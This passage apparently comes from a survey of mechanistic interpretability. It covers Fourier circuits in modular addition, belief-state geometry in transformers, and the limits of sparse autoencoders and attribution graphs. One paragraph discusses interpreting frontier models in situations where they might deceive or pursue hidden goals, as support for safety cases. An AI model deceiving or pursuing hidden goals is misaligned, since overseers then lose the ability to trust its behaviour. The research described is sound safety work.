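There is some evidence for this. The quote circuit in the four-layer bridged model resembled the one in a deeper sparse model without bridges, so having to match a dense model did not lead to an obviously different solution. Draye and colleagues' converted GPT-2 copies letters with *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Ordinary transformers are also known to have these heads. However, the converted model started from GPT-2's weights, so it may have kept a circuit it already had.

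Dense and sparse models may also differ in the circuits they learn. A limit on nonzero weights favours algorithms that need few connections, such as averaging a single bracket signal. A dense model has no such limit and could combine many unreliable signals. It may also contain circuits that only manage interference between overlapping features, which a sparse model has less need for. Gao and colleagues suggest studying such differences by comparing coupled models. Even if the motifs do recur, researchers with a catalogue of them would know what to look for but would still need coordinates in which to find it.

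Transparent models can also be used to test methods meant for dense ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model in which only a few MLP neurons are active at once and most neurons have a single clear meaning. Because researchers know what those neurons mean, they can check whether a feature-finding method recovers them. This use is more modest and doesn't require the transparent and dense models' circuits to match, but a method could do well on the transparent model and still fail on a model whose features are in heavy superposition.

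Gao and colleagues' second proposal is to train a sparse model and bridges on a narrow set of texts in which a frontier model might deceive, refuse a request or pursue a goal. They do not expect this to explain the whole model, but they think it could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The proposal works only if the topic is narrow enough for a sparse model of practical size to reproduce the relevant computation. That may be true for refusing a few kinds of request, but deception seems harder because recognising an opportunity to deceive could draw on much of the frontier model's knowledge.

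The proposal also assumes that the sparse model learns the frontier model's method rather than another that gives the same results on the chosen texts. Suppose every harmful request in the training set contains an obviously dangerous word. The sparse model could learn to detect those words while the frontier model infers the user's intent. Their outputs would match, and the bridges might translate well too, because the frontier model also represents the words. Drori's pronoun task had the same problem, since two rules agreed on all the sentences used for pruning. Harmful requests without such words would reveal the difference, but the researchers would already have to suspect that the sparse model was using the words to include them.

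## Deriving the coordinates from the task

It can be hard to tell whether a dense model uses the coordinates that a bridge assigns to it. For some tasks, researchers can use mathematics alone to predict which variables a good solution needs, then look for them in an ordinary transformer without changing it or coupling it to anything. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition and for predicting text generated by a known random process.

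### Adding by rotation

*Modular addition* keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 gives 3, the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. Adding 1 always turns the hand by 30 degrees, so the task has the symmetry of a circle. This suggests using sines and cosines as coordinates, because adding any number just rotates a sine-cosine pair. *Fourier analysis* rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of sines and cosines of different frequencies.

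To add 7 and 8 this way, we first turn them into the angles 210 and 240 degrees. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The school formulas for the sum of two angles then give

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three steps of 30, so the answer is 3.

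A network also has to score every possible answer. It can use the cosine of the angle between each candidate and the result, so the right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. A second frequency widens the gap. If each step turns the hand by 150 degrees instead of 30, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any wrong one.

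### Finding the frequencies in a trained transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The model soon memorised these pairs but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*.

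The researchers applied a Fourier transform to the model's embedding matrix, treating the 113 number tokens as positions around a circle. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had large components, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The residual stream's arbitrary axes don't affect this analysis. The transform runs over the input tokens, which have a known order, and the researchers then measured the length of each resulting vector, which doesn't change when the stream is rotated.

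They found the same five frequencies at the output end of the network. The matrix that turns MLP neurons into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along one of the cosine directions, the neurons' combined activity was about 44.6 cos a cos b − 43.6 sin a sin b, with a and b measured as angles at that frequency. This is very close to a multiple of cos(a + b), which equals cos a cos b − sin a sin b. In each of the ten directions, the cosine or sine of the sum explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

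To test whether the model needed these directions, Nanda and colleagues removed them from the MLP's activations. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. When they kept only the ten directions, the loss fell by half. This evidence avoids the main problem with pruned circuits because the researchers chose the directions by their size in the weights, not by searching for the ablation that gave the best performance.

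The researchers also removed the five Fourier frequencies at earlier stages of training and found that the model had built its general method gradually, well before its accuracy on new pairs rose. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, where changing the weights showed that the frequencies mattered for accuracy. The coordinates therefore seem to come from the task rather than from something specific to transformers.

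### Same coordinates, disputed algorithm

Researchers still disagree about how such networks use the frequencies. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that there were two algorithms. The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles, as in the example above. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points on the circle, and the MLP computes the answer from that average. For 7 and 8, the average lies at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle, so the MLP has to give opposite points the same answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the average is the centre of the circle and the network needs another frequency.

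Zhong and colleagues associated the Clock with ordinary trained attention and the Pizza with attention fixed to be uniform. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the published models. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at each group's activity before the ReLU. In both kinds of model, the inputs formed the filled disc that averaging would produce, rather than the circle that adding the angles would produce. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Nanda and colleagues' finding that the sum is present after the MLP is consistent with both accounts, since under either one the network would have computed the sum by then.

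In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the proposed algorithms as versions of one general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. They call this an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the theorem that identifies a number from its remainders. Under this strategy, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in the networks they trained.

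All these accounts use Fourier components, so the task's symmetry determined the coordinates but not the algorithm. For other tasks, it may not even determine the coordinates. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition and studies a generalisation to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. But McCracken and colleagues recount that a later study of networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions found a different mechanism, based on subsets of the group called cosets. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) adds that some modular operations have no known formula of this kind, which makes their circuits difficult to analyse exactly.

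### Beliefs about a hidden state

Text prediction has no simple symmetry, but *computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction, describes what a predictor has to remember about the past. The theory is easiest to apply to a *hidden Markov process*, which is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a *belief state*, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

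Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. From state 1, it emits A and stays in state 1 with probability 0.765. From state 2 or state 3, it emits A and moves to state 1 with probability 0.0425. Suppose an observer thinks all three states are equally likely and then sees an A. The probability of seeing A and ending in state 1 is

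(0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3 = 0.283.

The same calculation gives 0.025 each for ending in state 2 and state 3. The three probabilities add up to 0.333, the total probability of an A, and dividing each by this total gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, another update gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. A sequence of tokens produces copies within copies, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

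### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3. They gave the model token sequences and calculated the correct belief for each one. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c closest to the correct belief, where a is the model's residual vector. The resulting points reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

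This works with arbitrary axes because the theory predicts a shape and the regression finds where that shape lies in the residual stream. If we rotate the stream by R, replacing W with WRᵀ gives the same picture. The researchers also trained the model with stochastic gradient descent, so the stream probably lacked even the special axes that Adam tends to produce.

A regression could in principle create the shape it was meant to detect, but several checks make this unlikely. W and c contain fewer than 200 numbers, while three tokens and ten positions allow 59,049 full-length sequences. A map fitted to 20% of the data reproduced the fractal on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

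Using Mess3 leaves a different ambiguity, because its belief state and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so any linear map that finds one also finds the other. The fractal may therefore show only that the model represents its prediction of the next token.

To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the belief states only when it used all the layers together, which also gave it more parameters to fit.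 The results are good evidence that the model keeps information about tokens beyond the next one, but the researchers did not test how it updates or uses that information.

The theory specifies what a predictor has to keep track of, but it doesn't require a network to represent this linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without a linear representation of its belief states. Experiments found such a representation in trained transformers, but this result may not hold for other models or processes.

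### Dividing beliefs into parts

A belief about n hidden states needs n − 1 dimensions. If text depended on just 20 independent hidden variables with three values each, there would be about 3.5 billion combined states, far more than the dimensions in any residual stream. But an observer could keep a separate belief about each variable, which would take only 40 dimensions. This loses no information as long as the variables remain independent once the observer has seen the tokens.

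Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers represent several independent processes with one combined belief or a separate belief for each. They ran five small processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. A single combined belief would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs would vary in 10. In the trained model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, compared with the 135 that a combined belief would need. The representations of the five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. Results were similar with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which is large enough to hold the combined belief.

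The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs were no longer fully accurate. At every noise level, the model still compressed its activations to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded them only later, if at all. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate parts. It may just mean that training makes the easiest improvements first. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to processes that influence each other and reports that researchers can change a transformer's belief about one process without changing its belief about the other.

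If large language models divide their beliefs in the same way, their residual streams contain many small subspaces that researchers could study one at a time. But the researchers found the subspaces in these experiments by varying one hidden process while holding the others fixed, which requires knowing the processes in advance. Each part's belief also corresponded exactly to the probabilities of that part's next output, so the five-part experiments have the same ambiguity as Mess3.

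### Tests on large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied the theory to six existing models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without training the models on hidden Markov processes, they had each one infer the pattern from a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 processes, 30 of them newly invented. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities could.

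However, one of their controls shows how easily a linear map can find structure that a model has no reason to use. They gave the models letters drawn independently at random, with no hidden state to track, and calculated the beliefs an observer would form by wrongly assuming that one of the hidden processes had generated the letters. In three of the four main examples, a linear map recovered these beliefs surprisingly well. A belief depends mostly on the last few tokens, so a regression can recover most of it from a model that remembers those tokens. R² was usually higher on text from the real process, and this difference is better evidence than a high R² alone.

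Balcells and colleagues also changed the models' activations to represent a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the predictions shifted to those the new belief implied, with accuracy close to the unmodified model's. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. The result shows that the models use something in these directions. But changing a belief usually also changes the next-token probabilities that depend on it, so the researchers could not determine whether the additional information about the future affects later predictions.

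These prompts were strings of letters such as "F Q V F", far from ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer by adding a known hidden variable to readable text. While a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the push had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring direction. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone.

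The new model's activations predicted the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A comparison model reached 0.41 on the same text, although it was trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions. Most of the score therefore comes from information about which direction is active, and only about 0.08 from information about how the variable moves. The average activations for the eight directions gave clearer evidence that the new model represents this movement. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange the directions in a ring, the true order fitted best in the new model but did not stand out in the comparison model.

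Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs to use as targets for a regression. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore searched for the shape alone in Gemma-2-9B, looking for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose combined activity formed a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. For five of the 13 candidate groups, describing the activity as a mixture of the shape's corners predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test.

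Only one candidate both passed the test and responded convincingly to steering, and its corners seemed to represent first, second and third person. Even this case is weak, because the candidate passed only near the corners, where a single feature should already do well, and a language model judging the text could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. The other candidates' steering scores were no better than the random groups'. The search also took its directions from the SAE, so the theory of belief states supplied only the shape to look for.

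## Learning a sparse dictionary from activations

Theory specifies what a good predictor should represent for modular addition and hidden Markov processes, but not for ordinary text. Researchers therefore need another source of coordinates for most of what a language model does. The most common choice is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which assumes only that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a learned *dictionary*.

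### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE receives an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives a list z of nonnegative numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary. This list is the *code*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. If the columns of a matrix D are the directions and b is a constant vector, the reconstruction is Dz + b. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the standard objective, which is to minimise the average over all activations of

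‖Dz + b − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

where every direction has length 1 and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in z. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity in the code, and λ sets the balance between them. *TopK* SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in each code. A small one might have 4,096 directions for activations with 768 coordinates, and use 40 directions for each token.

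This method doesn't need meaningful axes. If we rotate the residual stream, rotating D and b in the same way leaves both terms of the objective and all the codes unchanged. Sparsity replaces the given basis, much as the limit on nonzero weights does in a weight-sparse transformer. But training enforces that limit, whereas nothing in a dense model's training requires each activation to be a combination of a few directions. The activations may not have this form, and even if they do, more than one dictionary may describe them this way.

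### Three directions in a plane

The earlier example of superposition had three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any two of them are linearly independent, but all three add up to zero, so they are linearly dependent. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, which here is 3.

If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different descriptions with at most m active features each. Subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which is impossible because any such set of directions is independent. With a spark of 3, the condition holds for one active feature (3 > 2) but fails for two (3 < 4). Since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, the same vector can be described as the first two features at strength 1 or as the third feature at strength −1.

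Strengths in an SAE usually can't be negative, which removes this ambiguity. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and a vector inside a wedge is a positive combination of the two directions at its edges and of no other pair. But this helps only if we already know the directions. If we replace each direction with its opposite, the new directions are also 120 degrees apart, and they also describe every vector in the plane with at most two positive strengths. If the data fill the plane, we can't use reconstruction error to determine which dictionary is right.

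The sparsity penalty might favor the true dictionary over its opposite. With the true dictionary, an input with one feature active at strength 1 has a total activity of 1, and an input with two has a total of 2. The opposite dictionary swaps these totals, because d₁ = (−d₂) + (−d₃) and d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. The true dictionary therefore has the lower average penalty only if fewer than half of the inputs have two active features. So an SAE can find the right directions here if features rarely occur together, but it can learn the wrong ones if they often do.

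### Guarantees of recovery

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a classical theorem to SAEs. If two dictionaries of the same size both meet the spark condition, and both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of examples with k active features per example, then they are identical except for the order and scale of their directions. The theorem uses a set of k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k directions from the dictionary. For 40 out of 4,096 directions, this is more than 10¹⁹⁴ examples. No training run can include that many, though fewer may be enough.

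Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages the theorem's other conditions. In a toy problem with 16 known features in eight dimensions, the directions found by TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But SAEs trained on language models don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

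Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, take the SAE's simple encoder into account. They assume that features occur independently, that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and that the SAE has at least as many directions as features. Under these assumptions, the true directions become an optimal solution as the probability that any given feature is active approaches zero, and the only optimal solution if the SAE has exactly as many directions as features. In this limit, almost every input has at most one active feature, so features almost never interfere.

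When features are less sparse, an SAE can lose some of them completely. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features with directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the directions add up to zero. Subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the vector unchanged, so no method could tell the original strengths from 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But the SAE also misses the second feature's remaining 0.2, because its encoder measures the vector along each direction separately and doesn't correct for the overlap between directions.

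The theorem's assumptions are far from normal practice. It assumes one feature per token, but SAEs for language models typically use dozens. It also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product, which limits a dictionary in d dimensions to at most 2d directions. With 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536, and even the small SAE above has 4,096 directions. The theorem explains well why sparsity helps, but its guarantee doesn't apply to a dictionary of this size.

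Both theorems concern ideal solutions, which training might not reach. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a simplified version of one training rule does reach the true directions. The full rule, *bias adaptation*, adjusts each SAE neuron's bias so that the neuron is active at a chosen frequency. In the simplified version, the bias is fixed and the neurons learn independently. The proof assumes random feature directions, a few active features per input, and features of roughly similar frequency and strength. Under these assumptions, with enough neurons and a suitable bias, at least one neuron learns to point almost exactly along each true direction.

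Another condition seems especially unrealistic for language. When one feature is active, the chance that any particular second feature is also active must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For 4,096 features, 1/√n is 1.6%. If 40 features were active on every token, chosen evenly at random, that chance would already be about 1%. Real features are not random, and a feature for Texas probably occurs with one for the United States much more often than that. In simulations, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

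The proof also requires an enormous SAE. With three equally strong features per input and neurons active 1% of the time, the SAE needs about a million neurons per feature, although the simulations used at most three per feature. The practical version of the rule works on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that model's true features are unknown, so Chen and colleagues could test only whether separate training runs agree.

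### Stable directions with unstable codes

Two runs might also learn the same dictionary but represent the same input with different features. Suppose a plane contains four dictionary directions, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. A vector at 45 degrees is an equal mixture of the outer two, but also of the inner two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as well but activates different features on some inputs.

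Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if their reconstruction errors are small, features occur in varied enough combinations, and the directions active on any pair of real inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. Older theorems need a similar condition to hold for every possible combination of directions, which is impossible to check. This theorem needs it only for combinations that occur, so they can estimate from data whether it holds.

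They did this for layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 4,096 directions and 40 active features. In the table, overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Departure from perpendicular | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
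| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also trained toward perpendicular directions | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also given a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two ordinary SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. Allowing negative strengths raises this to about 31. But training toward the theorem's condition made the codes less stable, and the most accurate SAE had the least stable codes. The condition helped when the researchers kept the finished dictionaries and found the codes with a slower iterative solver, where the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.47.

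On synthetic data with random directions, the design in the last row reached an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues attribute its poor stability on Pythia to optimisation difficulties. Another possible reason is that Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 directions. Since the researchers scaled the activations to length 1, the errors in the table are roughly 15–18% of the activations' squared length. The theorem assumes small errors, and these are probably too large for its guarantee to mean much.

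### A theory of atomic features

Most uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of directions and the same number of active features, but researchers don't know the right value of either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem that allows both to vary. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from some dictionary, that any 2K of the dictionary's directions are clearly independent, and that every combination of K features occurs with varied strengths. Then no other exact dictionary of any size can use fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. The paper calls the features of this unique efficient dictionary *atomic*.

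They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk with tree" would save effort until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would take two words, the combined one and another meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the two things occur separately.

Nobody can check the assumptions directly. For 40 active features out of 4,096, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations, and many of them probably never occur in text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. A second theorem makes the theory testable. It concerns SAEs that are too small to hold all the atomic features, and predicts that they will still recover the most common ones. This requires that no feature always accompanies another and that training gets close to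 the lowest possible error. Together with an extension to features that do occur in hierarchies, it leads to three predictions:

- Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough SAE should contain both general features and their subtypes.

These predictions were tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction SAEs had a match in every larger one. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different texts, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance. For letter prefixes, cities and biological species, the two largest SAE sizes gave the best recovery at every level of the hierarchy.

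This is the best evidence so far against the view that SAE features keep changing as the dictionary grows, but it is weaker evidence for atomic features. A match needed a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The SAEs were much more stable than the theorem guarantees. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size. For 4,096 directions, that is 64 times an unknown constant, while nearly 3,000 directions persisted. Atomic features could explain this stability, but so could regularities in the text that any reasonable model would reflect. An embedding of a whole text also differs from the internal state of a model that generates text, so the predictions need testing on such internal states too.

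### Why features split

When researchers train larger SAEs on the same activations, several narrower features often replace a general one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols, may split into one for digits and another for letters. This split does not by itself show that the model has no general representation of base64.

Dorrell shows that a sparse dictionary can split a general concept into specific features even when the model represents the general concept. Suppose every base64 token activates a general direction g and one specific direction, a for digits or b for letters. The three directions are perpendicular, and each has strength 1 when active. A dictionary of g, a and b has a total activity of 2 on each token. A dictionary of (g + a)/√2 and (g + b)/√2 has a total activity of √2, or about 1.41, and needs one direction fewer. The sparsity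 penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, which has no separate feature for base64. More generally, Dorrell proves that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only while another feature is active.

This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' third prediction, but the two theories concern different objectives. The objective for Dorrell's SAEs penalises every unit of activity, while a TopK SAE can use its k features without penalty. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, SAEs of intermediate size recovered the feature for words beginning with "a" less well than smaller and larger ones did. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. Splitting is therefore poor evidence about how a model organises its concepts, since the analyst's choice of sparsity can create or remove it.

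Dorrell also finds that SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly fail to satisfy them as the data becomes less similar to it. An SAE's features therefore reflect both the model and the SAE's training text. This is one reason some researchers prefer to decompose the model's weights.

### Agreement across random seeds

If an SAE finds real features of a model, another SAE trained from a different random start should find them too. Song and colleagues tested this on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 16,384 directions. They paired each direction from one run with one from another to maximize the average cosine similarity, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs.

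Agreement was much higher for features that were active more often. Features active less than about twice per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. About 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how closely the descriptions matched in a sample of these pairs, and the average was 8.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

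Other studies have found less consistency across training runs. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Part of the difference arises because they counted close matches, whereas Song and colleagues averaged over all pairs. Paulo and Belrose also used a much larger dictionary, which probably contained more rare features.

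The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, while Chen and colleagues found them less consistent than both standard training and their own method, bias adaptation. Standard training was more consistent than bias adaptation in three of Chen and colleagues' four comparisons. But they compared only the most strongly or distinctively active 0.05% or 0.3% of 66,000 neurons, about 33 or 200 neurons. Song and colleagues included every feature and chose the settings that made each kind of SAE most consistent. Both results may be right, because a method can be consistent for its clearest features and inconsistent for the rest.

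SAEs from different runs can disagree even when their features are close to the true ones. In a synthetic test with 80 true features and 160 available directions, SAEs matched the truth with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. Several learned directions can be good versions of one true feature, and different runs learn different ones. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the model, because every run has the same objective and training text.

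### Features that are active most of the time

Some SAE features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which is strange because SAEs are trained to learn features that are rarely active. These dense features could be training errors. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B by removing the dense features' directions from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of as many sparse features, the new SAE learned dense features as before. The frequent activity therefore comes from particular directions in the residual stream.

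Dense features usually come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a nonnegative code needs two features to describe a line along which values can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found several functions for these lines, including tracking position in a sentence and promoting tokens that begin with a certain letter. They also changed one pair near the output, which altered how uncertain the model was about the next token. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed, so the model seems to adjust its confidence partly through the length of the residual vector.

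Some dense features seem to change meaning from one passage to another. In one passage, a pair of these features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which side each continuation resembled. This judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. The features may temporarily store the current topic, but they could also have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

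These results weaken the assumption behind SAEs more than unstable training does. A model needs information about position in the sentence at every token, so there is no reason to expect its representation of position to be sparse. If a direction represents different things in different texts, a list that gives each direction a fixed label will also be incomplete, even if every training run finds the same list.

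### Readable features in untrained models

Many studies judge an SAE by whether people or language models can describe its features, but features can be easy to describe even when the model has learned nothing about language. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the features were about as easy to describe as those from trained models. A random transformer's residual stream still contains information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word just because the text contains that word.

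The dictionary may not need much training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. Readable descriptions therefore don't show that an SAE's features correspond to anything the model learned or uses. Standard controls should include a comparison with a randomly initialised model and tests that change a feature and measure the effect on the output.

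Another test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures the loss. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao did this at a single layer of GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million features. The loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Low loss doesn't guarantee stable features either. In Nelson and colleagues' tests, the SAE with the more powerful encoder gave Pythia a lower loss than the ordinary TopK SAE (3.91 nats against 3.97), but its codes agreed less across runs.

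### From features to computation

An SAE describes the model's state at one layer, but not how the features at that layer produce those at the next. *Transcoders*, mentioned earlier, describe part of this process, because each one predicts an MLP's output from its input through a few active features.

Suppose feature i in an early transcoder writes along a direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later one reads along a direction eⱼ. When feature i has strength zᵢ, it adds zᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ) to the input of feature j, leaving aside attention and normalisation. The dot product doesn't depend on the text, so it acts as a weight between the two features. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change it. Transcoders therefore give a dense model something like the table of connections that researchers can read from a bilinear or sparse one, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed in 2024.

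These input-independent weights are very noisy. Suppose a model has 10 million features with random directions of length 1 in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of two unrelated directions is typically about 0.016 in size. If a real connection to feature j has a weight of 0.05, roughly 7,000 unrelated features will have a larger weight by chance. Most of these features may never be active on the same text as feature j, in which case their weights have no effect. Sparse training is meant to remove these interference weights. To ignore them, the analyst needs data showing which features occur together.

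*Attribution graphs* avoid most of this noise by explaining one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. They run the model on a prompt, record which transcoder features are active, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The graph shows the largest contributions.

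In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to Sacramento. This intervention is much better evidence than a readable graph alone because it tests the intermediate step in the original model.

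But fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of the computation. A graph can show that a head copied information from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". In a multiple-choice question, most of the computation may be choosing which option to attend to, and the graph doesn't explain that choice. The error terms also carry information that no feature explains. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in one model with transcoders, its most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time. The Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

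### Useful handles without a complete account

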